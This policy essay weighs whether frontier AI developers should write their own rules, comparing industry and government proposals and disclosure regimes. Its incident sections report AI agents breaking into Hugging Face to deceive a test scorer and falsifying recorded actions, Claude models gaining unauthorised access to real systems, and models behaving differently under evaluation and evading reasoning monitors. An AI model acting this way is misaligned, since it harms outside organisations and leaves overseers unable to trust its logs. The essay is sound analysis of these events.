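# The argument that only AI developers understand frontier models well enough to write the rules for them

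## The argument and the people who make it

In the spring of 2023 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive and chairman of Google, argued in several interviews that the companies building artificial intelligence (AI) should decide how to restrain it, because nobody else understood it well enough. Executives, scholars and officials have since made versions of the same argument. They hold that governments know too little and move too slowly to govern the most capable AI models, so developers should write the rules, or at least take the lead in writing them.

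Schmidt made his first statements in April, when Elon Musk, the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak and others were asking for a six-month halt to the development of advanced systems. He opposed the halt, saying it would benefit China. He also opposed a quick government response, which he said would be "clumsy because there are very few people in government who understand this stuff" (Prakash, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause*, 2023). He preferred to let the industry try to get its act together. Around the same time, according to Fortune (2023), he suggested that the industry needed its own organisation to set controls, along with an agreement between companies and government.

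Schmidt went further in May on NBC's *Meet the Press*. Al-Sibai's *Ex-Google CEO Says We Should Trust AI Industry to Self-Regulate* quotes him as saying that "there's no way a non-industry person can understand what is possible", and that no one in government could get it right. He would rather have the existing companies define "reasonable boundaries". Hetzner's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation* gives two more of his reasons: governments that regulate early write restrictive rules, and an agreement among the "key players" could prevent a race to the bottom.

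Schmidt knew government well, having chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which in 2021 recommended that the United States put $40 billion into the technology. He also did not think that developers fully understood what they were building. In the April interview he said that large language models, as they grow, show "emergent behavior we don't understand", and he worried that companies would rush to release products without knowing what they were doing. He claimed that developers, though they understand their models imperfectly, still understand them better than anyone else does. He may not have held for long to the conclusion that developers should write the rules. In October 2023 the Harvard Gazette (2023), reporting on an event with Schmidt, described governments as leading the way on regulation, even though it might be tough to anticipate every misuse.

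### Frontier models, their developers and the public bodies around them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Regulators need a more precise definition, and Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt at one in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could pose severe risks to public safety. Foundation models are models that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. Their examples of dangerous capabilities include letting a non-expert design and make a new biological weapon, and evading human control. They chose the word "could" because nobody could reliably predict which models would have such capabilities, and they conceded that the definition was too imprecise for regulation.

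Later proposals define the scope of the law in other ways. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes a threshold of computing power in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposes in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* to use scores on benchmarks that a standards body chooses and regularly updates. So even deciding which models a law covers is a technical question.

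Few companies train frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind figure most in the debate, which also involves Meta and Musk's xAI. Among public bodies, the AI security institutes, which test frontier models, have the most direct technical knowledge. Britain has the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. American developers have worked with both, and have given CAISI models to evaluate before release under voluntary arrangements. An executive order of June 2026, however, put the National Security Agency in charge of evaluating potential risks, while OpenAI wanted civilian scientists at CAISI to do the job, as SiliconANGLE reported in *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026).

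As of September 2026, Congress had passed no general framework for frontier models. California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have laws that rely mainly on transparency, requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. The European Union has its AI Act, with a code of practice that several American companies have signed.

### The argument in five steps

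Schmidt gave the argument in fragments, as people do in interviews. In full it runs as follows.

1. Developers know things about frontier models that regulators do not, and good rules depend on that knowledge. Economists call such a gap an information asymmetry.
2. Regulators cannot acquire the knowledge in time to use it.
3. Law changes too slowly to keep up with the models. Legal scholars call this the pacing problem.
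4. Those who know a technology best should write the rules for it.
5. Self-regulation, in which companies write, apply and enforce the rules on their own conduct and no public body can overrule them, does better than the alternatives.

Therefore developers should write the rules for frontier models, and governments should leave them to it.

Schmidt asserted step 1 in his line about the "non-industry person". Taken literally, the line also implies step 2, since an outsider who cannot understand a model cannot learn to regulate it either. His remark about the "very few people in government" is weaker, because it describes staffing in 2023 and governments can hire. His preference for an agreement among key players belongs to step 5. He did not defend step 4, and his complaint about "premature" regulation is nearly the reverse of step 3, because he feared that law would arrive too early, while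 the pacing problem is that law arrives too late.

Not every step is necessary to the conclusion. Step 1 appears in nearly every version, but it doesn't by itself establish who should have authority. If developers know more, a government can make them disclose what they know or hire some of their staff. Step 2 rules out both responses, so the gap in knowledge would last even if the government spent money to close it.

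Step 3 is independent of the first two, because how quickly rules can change doesn't depend on how much the rule-makers know. A regulator with perfect knowledge could still be bound by an outdated statute, so someone who thinks government scientists are perfectly competent can still argue from speed alone. But that argument only supports keeping technical detail out of statutes, and a public agency with power to revise its own rules might meet that need as well as a company would.

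Steps 4 and 5 are different ways of getting from these facts to a conclusion about who should decide. Under step 4, knowledge itself gives developers a claim to write the rules, whatever the results. Under step 5, the claim depends on the results, and a defender needs only the modest further assumption that a society should choose the arrangement that works best, which makes step 4 unnecessary. Relying on step 4 without step 5 is harder to defend, because someone who does so must recommend that developers write the rules even if they would write them badly or in their own favour.

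The first four steps also concern only the *writing* of rules, whereas pure self-regulation has companies apply the rules and punish breaches too. Knowing how a model behaves is a reason to have someone help design a test for it, but a much less obvious reason to let the same person mark the test. Only step 5 extends to applying and enforcing the rules, so the case for pure self-regulation rests on that step. The first three steps are the usual grounds for believing it, but a person can also favour self-regulation because public regulation costs too much, or because a foreign rival would profit from the delay.

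### From self-regulation to public rules

People who accept some part of this reasoning draw quite different conclusions from it. The arrangements they propose run from companies that answer to no regulator to companies that only advise one:

| Arrangement | Who writes the technical rules | Who can overrule them | Steps it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure self-regulation | The companies | No public body | 5, usually with 1, 2 and 3 as support |
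| Public promises under general law | The companies | No one in advance; an agency may sue a company that breaks its promise | 5 in a weaker form, often with 3 as support |
| Supervised self-regulation | An industry-run body | A public agency, which can approve, change or strike down rules | 1 and 3, with 2 true only in part |
| Management-based regulation | Each company, in a safety plan that the law obliges it to write and follow | The legislature and whoever enforces the duty | 1, with some help from 3 |
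| Public rules with industry advice | A legislature or agency | The legislature and the courts | 1 only |

The case for supervised self-regulation depends on a limited version of step 2, in which regulators know less than the industry but still know a good deal. It makes sense for an industry body to write the rules if public officials could not draft them unaided, but the supervising agency has to recognise a bad rule when the body submits one. If regulators cannot understand frontier models at all, they cannot supervise the body, and the arrangement becomes pure self-regulation.

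The position at the bottom of the table, public rules with industry advice, conflicts with step 2. Regulators can use advice only if they can follow it, so people who hold this position must think that step 2 is false, or at least that developers can teach regulators enough. A contributor to an April 2026 debate in Semafor, titled *Debatable*, took roughly this view, wanting to combine the private sector's "deep-bench knowledge" with public oversight. The contributor shares Schmidt's first premise but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion.

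### Where the speakers of 2025 and 2026 stand

Even in 2023 Schmidt did not speak for everyone in the industry. "Frontier AI Regulation", by Anderljung and colleagues, called self-regulation "an important first step" but said it was unlikely to be sufficient without government intervention. Its authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, alongside academics and policy researchers, though not every author endorsed every claim. By 2026 the heads of the leading companies had come to the same view of self-regulation, and its most prominent defence came from outside those companies.

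The argument came in part from the White House. In late September 2026 Donald Trump described a voluntary accord with six technology companies as "tremendous self-policing", a phrase quoted in Michael Hiltzik's Los Angeles Times column *Of course the government should regulate AI*. Trump had also declared that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to The Daily Beast's *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation*. His administration has acted less consistently than he has spoken. *Behind the Curtain*, in Axios, reported that officials conceded in private that a wholly hands-off approach was untenable, and that they intervened twice in the summer of 2026 over the release of frontier models. In July the White House was also reviewing a proposal for an industry-funded regulator, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy.

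The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defended the accord mostly on the grounds of flexibility. Cato argues that companies can adjust their own controls as capabilities change and pick an auditor without waiting for the state to license one. Since the companies made their promises in public, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, might be able to punish a company that breaks them. This places Cato in the second row of the table, a step away from pure self-regulation. In its account, auditors have the most important technical knowledge as much as developers do, so its defence does not depend on Schmidt's claim that outsiders cannot understand. Cato also admits that the accord would not bind a new laboratory that never signed it, and that nobody has specified what sanctions the government may use.

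David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, relies even less on what developers know. Objecting to Amodei's proposals in August 2026, he said that a federal regulator would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state motor-vehicle offices that Americans associate with queues. He argued that models would wait in line for approval and that the United States would handicap itself against China, which he said accepts no such constraint (Fortune 2026). If these reasons for step 5 are sound, they would apply however well informed the regulator was.

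Hassabis's position is in the middle of the range. In July 2026 he proposed a federally overseen standards body, paid for mostly by industry, whose reviews would start as voluntary and could become compulsory. He compared it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers. Fortune (2026) reported that Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, Jack Dorsey of Block and Aaron Levie of Box endorsed the idea, and Axios reported praise from Altman and Musk. His reasons include attracting world-class technical staff and keeping tests up to date, which are concerns about steps 2 and 3. But he does not claim that developers have the answers, and writes that advances at the frontier are outpacing "our understanding of the technology" and that "even the experts disagree".

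The position of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is harder to classify because his emphasis has changed more than once. He has said that when he first testified to Congress in 2023, he expected it to create a "basic framework" for advanced AI. Back before the Senate in May 2025, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) noted the contrast with 2023. In a letter that August, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat developers as compliant with the state's rules if they signed a parallel framework such as the EU code or entered a safety agreement with a federal agency.

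OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law published in June, says that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules. Developers would have to publish their safety frameworks, hire independent auditors every year and submit their most capable models to CAISI before release. CAISI could recommend mitigations but not approve or block a release, and if it missed a statutory deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. Federal law would displace state laws on the same risks. Much of this is management-based regulation, with government testing added and the release decision left to the developer. OpenAI also differs from Schmidt on steps 1 and 2. It notes that the federal government has knowledge no company can replicate, including classified intelligence and expertise in chemical, biological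 and nuclear defence, and it expects CAISI to become competent if Congress gives it money, authority and freedom to hire.

OpenAI took a firmer position on regulation over the summer. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) links the change to several incidents in which AI agents, including OpenAI's, accessed outside systems during testing. In August OpenAI asked California to add requirements to SB 53. In September Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national regulation in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) and endorsed four California bills, some of which the company had earlier declined to support. He wrote that frontier laboratories now "largely set their own rules" and that democratically accountable standards should replace that system, with industry standards adding to the law but not replacing it.

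In an interview for Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman attributed Congress's failure to act to the pace of the technology and the difficulty of knowing what to regulate. Those are steps 1 and 3 of the argument, but he did not conclude that companies should take Congress's place. Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026) reports, however, that he said in September that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress.

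Altman supports binding law, but in an October interview with Politico he favoured a "lighter-touch" approach and said that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and people's freedom to use it. He made an exception for catastrophic risks, such as a serious loss of control to AI. Digital Trends' *OpenAI CEO says AI will cause some bad things* reports that he also supports tougher rules in some areas and agreed with Amodei's call to slow the most advanced systems. He has proposed a US-led international forum, which he compares to the International Atomic Energy Agency, to certify countries and companies.

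Amodei would give the government the most authority. In June 2026 he proposed a regime like that of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. A qualified third party would test every model above the compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Based on the results, the government could block or reverse a release. The testers might be public officials or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

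Amodei holds this position even though he accepts much of the opposing argument. He agrees that regulators often lack the information they need and that legislation moves very slowly. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, the difficulty of foreseeing a technology's effects before it is too late to manage them easily. These points persuaded Anthropic in 2023 and 2024 that detailed law would probably miss the real dangers, and the company later backed transparency laws, which would produce evidence for better rules. Amodei thinks that evidence has now arrived, chiefly through the hacking ability of Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview. He concludes from the slowness of law that legislators must start sooner, while defenders of self-regulation conclude that legislators should stand aside.

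The heads of the three companies most often at the frontier all want outside testing before release, and all envisage binding requirements in some form. They disagree mainly about who should decide whether a model is released. Amodei would give that decision to a government agency and Hassabis to an industry-funded body under federal oversight, while OpenAI's blueprint leaves it to the developer.

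### The charge that developers want only the law they have designed

Critics doubt that the companies making these requests are giving up control. Hiltzik writes that the industry welcomes regulation "as long as it's regulation it has designed". He compares the AI executives to Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency magnate, who in 2022 asked Congress to put digital assets under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. That agency was underfunded and overworked, while the alternative, the Securities and Exchange Commission, was well funded and sceptical of crypto. Hiltzik fears that CAISI could serve the AI companies in the same way, since so many of them belong to an AI standards consortium run by its parent institute. He also cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the FTC, who argues that product liability and other laws already apply to AI, and that policymakers should look to those laws before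 the essays of chief executives.

The most specific support for the charge comes from the Institute for Security and Technology's close reading of OpenAI's blueprint. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI had worked out the displacement of state law well but had left the methods of measurement, the definitions of thresholds and the institutions that would do the assessing far less developed, though everything else depends on them. This fits the charge, but it could also have an innocent explanation. OpenAI said openly that it was offering guiding principles and expected others to settle the details, and a provision displacing state law is much easier to draft than a measure of dangerous capability.

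Other critics point to the developers' conduct. Fortune (2026) reported that Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, considered an OpenAI policy paper of April 2026 a real improvement on its predecessors, but also drew attention to lobbying by OpenAI executives with Leading the Future, a well-funded political group. When OpenAI asked California for more rules in August, Fortune (2026) raised the suspicion of a "regulatory moat", meaning rules that large firms can afford and their competitors cannot. Axios makes a similar point about certification in general. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers, security teams and technical staff needed for a complex process, while start-ups and developers of open models do not. If rules meant to protect the public ended up protecting those three firms, that would be a form of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve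 the industry it regulates.

The companies reply that their proposals leave small firms alone. Lehane would apply the requirements only to the few well-resourced laboratories developing the most capable systems. Anthropic says the same of its own proposals, and the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, in *Шефът на OpenAI*, reports that Amodei insists its proposals aim to slow the largest AI companies and favour their smaller rivals. The exemption answers the complaint for ordinary start-ups, but it does less for a company about to reach the frontier, which would then face the full cost of certification.

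The charge is stronger against some proposals than others. Amodei has asked for a government power to block releases, including Anthropic's, and a company is unlikely to invent such a power purely for its own convenience. The charge applies more strongly to OpenAI's blueprint, because it leaves the decision to release with the developer. But the critics' deeper worry applies to both proposals, since it concerns who supplies the content of a law more than who enacts it. Congress could enact a statute that belongs in the last row of the table and still take its thresholds, tests and deadlines from a developer's draft. If legislators lacked the means to check that draft, developers would still have written the rules.

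## What developers know about their models, and what they do not

To check a developer's draft rules, a legislator would need at least some of the developer's knowledge, and how much she can get depends on the kind of knowledge. Step 1 of the argument does not distinguish between kinds, and neither does Schmidt's line about the "non-industry person", where "understand" could mean at least four things.

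One kind of understanding is access to facts, such as how much computing power went into a model, what data its makers used, which unreleased models exist and what internal tests found. A second is practical skill in training and testing models. A third is scientific understanding, the ability to explain why a model behaves as it does and predict what it will do next. The fourth is knowledge of a model's effects in the world, including what it could contribute to a biological weapon, how well a hospital's network would withstand an attack that used the model, how it affects jobs and how existing law applies to it.

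Some kinds of knowledge about models are easier to share than others. A company can send a regulator a test result the same day, but skill passes slowly from person to person, mostly through working together. Developers can't share explanations of their models' behaviour where nobody has them. They never held most of the knowledge about their models' effects, which belongs to biologists, network defenders, labour economists and lawyers.

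### Facts that only the company holds

Developers' biggest advantage over outsiders is their access to the models. Once a model is on sale, outsiders can learn about it from customers' complaints, researchers' tests and journalists' reports. They have no such sources for a model that runs only inside the company. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, call this internal deployment, meaning that a system is working and producing value, but only within the organisation that built it. Such systems often have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the systems customers use. They may read the company's code, start training runs or direct other models. Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators have no reliable way to determine for themselves which internal systems exist or what they can do.

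Kwon and Casper compared four laws and proposals as they stood in January 2026. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both cover internal use, but under both the state receives summaries of risk rather than the underlying test data, and neither provides for independent verification. Only New York requires developers to register. In the European Union, a developer must write a detailed report on a model when it puts the model on the market, but for internal systems the main document is a more general safety framework. A proposed federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand code, data and a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. But officials would already have to know which company to ask, and they could enforce the law only once a system was released outside the company. Kwon and Casper call the problem circular because oversight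 requires information that only oversight could compel.

All of this supports step 1. It supports step 2 much less, because the missing facts are not especially difficult to understand. An official can read a list of the models a company is running, with their test results, without ever having trained a model. Kwon and Casper point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has inspectors on site with real-time monitoring data, and that drug companies must give the Food and Drug Administration their trial protocols and results before and during testing. A statute could require something similar of AI developers. It would need careful drafting, since staff may retrain an internal system continuously and a quarterly summary could be out of date when it arrives. Still, officials lack these facts because no law requires developers to disclose them, which is a weak reason to let developers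 write the law.

For now, outsiders mostly learn these facts when the company chooses to publish them. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) says that in August 2026 Anthropic revealed it had built, but did not plan to release, a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disclosed this in one of the risk reports it issues every three to six months. In the same report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months.

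*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) tries to identify the limits of disclosure. Rost contrasts frontier models with COMPAS, a statistical tool that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS is opaque because its maker treats the method as a trade secret, and a reviewer with statistical training could assess it if the maker disclosed it. Rost argues that frontier models are different because some of them detect that they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, so even full access to weights and training logs does not show how they will behave elsewhere. He rated six governance arrangements by himself and offers the resulting pattern as a hypothesis. He warns that his sample cannot separate the effect of more capable systems from the effect of weaker institutions. Even without the ratings, the distinction is useful because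 it identifies a kind of opacity that also affects developers, who find it hard to assess a model that behaves differently under test, whereas the maker of COMPAS can examine its own method.

### Skill, and knowledge of the world outside

Very few people have trained a frontier model, if only because very few organisations can pay for the computing power. Much of what they know is judgement about which problems matter and which fixes work, and a company could not write it all down for a regulator.

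Skill in testing is less concentrated. Anthropic regularly has outside firms build and help run its cybersecurity evaluations. It reports in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that these firms offer more diverse environments than it could build alone. Government testers also produce results that developers cite (see the next section). Hassabis expects more of this skill to move outside the laboratories. Under his proposal, the standards body would at first develop its tests in consultation with the laboratories, but would eventually write its own and keep them secret from the laboratories so that developers could not tune their models to pass.

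Developers can see how customers use their models, which is their one real advantage in understanding the models' effects on the world. This advantage also comes from access, and a company could share the usage data in aggregated form. To understand other effects, developers depend on other people. A software engineer at an AI company can measure whether a model answers questions about viruses correctly, but a virologist is needed to judge whether the answers would help anyone in a laboratory. Employers and statistical agencies hold the records that would show an effect on jobs. Hassabis writes that technologists alone should not resolve the economic and philosophical questions that AI raises, even if the technical problems can be solved.

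### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. The incident is a fair way to judge how much a developer knows, because it began on OpenAI's own machines, in tests its own staff had started. It also happened in the hidden part of the industry that Kwon and Casper describe. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a law that applied only on release would not have covered it.

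The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened, and who noticed |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and sees agents reaching the internet when they should not. |
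| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to agents using the message board, and on-call staff decide that the evaluation need not stop. |
| 4–5 July | Agent activity knocks out an internal service, and OpenAI opens a security incident. Rebuilding the service happens to erase the message board. |
| 8 July | With evaluations running again, agents set up a new message board. |
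| 11–13 July | The intrusion into Hugging Face reaches its height. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion publicly. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the breach has affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems starts an internal investigation. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach. |
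| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible. |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and outside investigators publish theirs. |

OpenAI had built the agents and was running them, but for about a week it did not know what they had done. On 17 July it still thought it might be a victim. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, draws on a talk by OpenAI staff at the Black Hat security conference to describe how the company learned the truth. It asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and was told that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

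Some people at OpenAI had known some of the facts since May. But the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or understand what it meant that the agents were communicating, and OpenAI concedes that it should have acted sooner on the early signals. It also had software that monitors a model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes as it works, but had not run it on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The company had another clue in its records, which showed that its models had never correctly solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The test's creators had already warned that some tasks might be impossible.

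So a developer can have a fact in its logs for weeks without its staff knowing it. That weakens step 1 a little, because the argument depends on the people who would write the rules knowing what is in their company's logs. It is also a problem for supporters of disclosure, because a regulator who received the same logs in June might not have read them either.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion without OpenAI's inside knowledge. In its first public notice, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face's staff and agents had detected and stopped the activity on their systems, and had begun to reconstruct it, before the two companies made contact. The defenders could see what the intruder was doing to their servers, though OpenAI publicly identified the models responsible. OpenAI also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate its understanding of what the models had done, including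 on OpenAI's own network.

OpenAI then invited three outside researchers, two from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents later took part in the attack.

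Wijk and colleagues also gave a different account of the motive. OpenAI's preliminary notice had said that the models were looking for the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers, and that the main purpose of the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that the agents could make those answers look legitimate. According to OpenAI, the scorer did not perform the check that the agents were trying to get past, and the attack did not improve their scores. OpenAI's August account also describes the agents' preoccupation with the scorer, but it still names the search for solutions as a primary motive. Because OpenAI drew partly on the outsiders' work, it is hard to tell how far they corrected the company and how far both reached the same view independently.

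The disagreement affects what a developer needs to fix. If agents are trying to get the answers, the developer can hide the answers better. If they are trying to deceive the scorer, the developer has to worry about whether the test records are accurate. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified some of the recorded actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined. The falsifications they found were all small experiments, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones. Anyone who relies on such logs, inside or outside the company, needs a way to check them.

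### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to start searching its own records on 23 July. By the next day it had found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm that had built the tests, knew this. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar wrote that nothing in the company's answers suggested that its own systems would have caught the incidents.

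The search covered about 141,000 test runs but missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it in August, among runs it had overlooked, while assembling transcripts to share with METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Nolan (2026) reported that both companies paused some of their training after the incidents.

The failures described so far were failures to use available access. Explaining the models' behaviour proved harder. On 30 July Anthropic said the models had attacked real systems because they believed everything they could reach was part of a simulation. It judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure to make a model behave as its developer intends. Anthropic withdrew much of this in a later assessment, writing that it should not have made such strong claims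 about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own account of them.

Anthropic had changed its view after experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, altered the evidence it saw and watched whether its actions changed. When they made it clearer that the targets were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more readily but acted much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed the same computer outputs to fresh copies of the model without the preceding context, and the copies were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue the task.

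In July, Anthropic was cautiously optimistic because the most recent of the three models had stopped its attack when it recognised that the target was real. But when researchers reran the incident, the model continued the attack most of the time, so its original restraint may have been luck.

Anthropic could not find a definitive root cause for the biased reasoning. Its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. In Anthropic's simulation of the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. But the newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so Anthropic is unsure how far the improvement would carry over to real systems. One type of monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning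 persuaded it too. Anthropic calls the field "unsettled science".

OpenAI is similarly tentative. It says that training rewards "may have contributed" to its agents' behaviour, and that it believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training some models to work together. Anthropic and OpenAI have the most direct evidence, and their statements support Hassabis's remark that advances are outpacing understanding. A legislature could not get an explanation that Anthropic does not have, whether it required disclosure or left the rules to Anthropic.

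### Knowing more than anyone else

Defenders of the argument can accept all this and still make Schmidt's comparative claim that everyone else understands the models even less, and that somebody has to write the rules.

The events of July give proponents of this argument good evidence. Nearly everything that Wijk and colleagues learned came through OpenAI, which supplied about 1.2 million entries from the message board, some 1,300 transcripts and conversations with nine of its researchers. During the first two of their three visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, and they substantially expanded and revised their findings as the company provided more. They could not question the main model, though OpenAI told them that by then its own researchers could not either. The material was far too much for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. The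 same model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Anthropic's reassessment also drew on measurements of activity inside the model, which outsiders cannot make without the company's cooperation. Without the companies' logs, the public would know little more than that somebody's AI agent had broken into Hugging Face.

That reply is right within limits, but it mostly shows that outsiders lacked records rather than ability. Once three outside investigators had the transcripts, they needed six days to give a fuller account of the motive than OpenAI's first notice had. The main restrictions on their work were terms agreed with OpenAI, which set the period they would examine and could redact non-public information. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from what they noted in the text. Anthropic has since promised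 METR broader access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to staff who are free to share confidential information. METR wants this to become routine. The Decoder reports that METR has asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the worst of them, or at least review the investigations.

Developers would probably keep some of their lead in understanding models even under a strict disclosure duty. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded its agents for getting around obstacles in ways the company had not intended. Finding this out required the records of the training runs and people who could interpret them, and such people are scarce outside the companies. Regulators will find this knowledge the hardest to replace if rules are to govern how developers train models, and not only how they test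 and release them. The outside investigation cannot show whether regulators could replace it, because its terms excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training.

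## Whether governments can build the expertise

Step 2 of the argument is a prediction that regulators cannot acquire the developers' knowledge in time to use it. A single government that succeeded would be strong evidence against this prediction, while a failure would support it only if the government had made a serious attempt. Britain and the United States are useful to compare because each founded a public body to test frontier models in 2023, and they have treated those bodies very differently since.

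### What it would cost

Pay is the most obvious obstacle. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated what CAISI would need to carry out its tasks under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. IFP assumed that each technical employee would earn $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, and cost about $350,000 including overheads. It thought that senior researchers and team leaders would need higher salaries than that scale allows. CAISI's parent institute could pay them more under special hiring authorities, but no agency can offer shares in a company whose value is rising.

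Recruitment has gone badly in at least one federal programme. The Tech Force, which the government launched in December 2025 to bring in people with cyber skills, had hired only 10 people by late May, according to Defense One (2026). Few people may have wanted the jobs, or the government may have been slow to process those who did. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen (a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency), Tabassi (a former chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology) and Duffy worry more about supply. They expect people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way to be the scarcest resource, because such people increasingly work for private companies.

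Testing also takes computing power, which is one of the reasons Hassabis gives for wanting industry to provide most of his standards body's funding. IFP budgets less than $6 million a year for computing, out of a total of $84 million, based on 8 per cent of the cost of staff and overheads. The total may be too low, because IFP assumes that a test can run for many years before it needs major changes. Hassabis expects to update tests perhaps every quarter, and a benchmark stops being informative once most models score near the top.

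But even if IFP's estimate of $84 million were five times too low, a large state could still afford it. IFP points out that $84 million is about the price of one F-35 fighter, and that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its budget to AI testing as Britain does. CAISI had about $15 million in the 2026 financial year, part of it a loan. At IFP's cost per head, that would employ about 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The White House asked for $27 million for 2027, close to IFP's estimate for a minimal version of the centre. A bill in the House of Representatives would provide $20 million, the most that House budget rules allowed, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. So the American shortage of money largely reflects the government's priorities, and it is weak evidence that a government couldn't build the expertise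 if it wanted to.

### Access on the companies' terms

Skilled testers also need access to the models. Nguyen and colleagues write that companies currently grant it at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements, for one release at a time. This arrangement can leave out people who clearly need access. IFP found that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend American power grids and hospitals, still had no access to Claude Mythos Preview weeks after its release.

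Britain's dependence on AI companies is easier to measure. Its autumn 2026 budget included £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative. OpenAI and Anthropic are to add up to £200 million in model credits and access, according to *Budget Bytes*, a summary by techUK, the trade association for Britain's technology companies. If the companies provide the full amount, they will contribute more than the government. The companies won't necessarily interfere with the research, but officials will know how much of it depends on the companies' goodwill.

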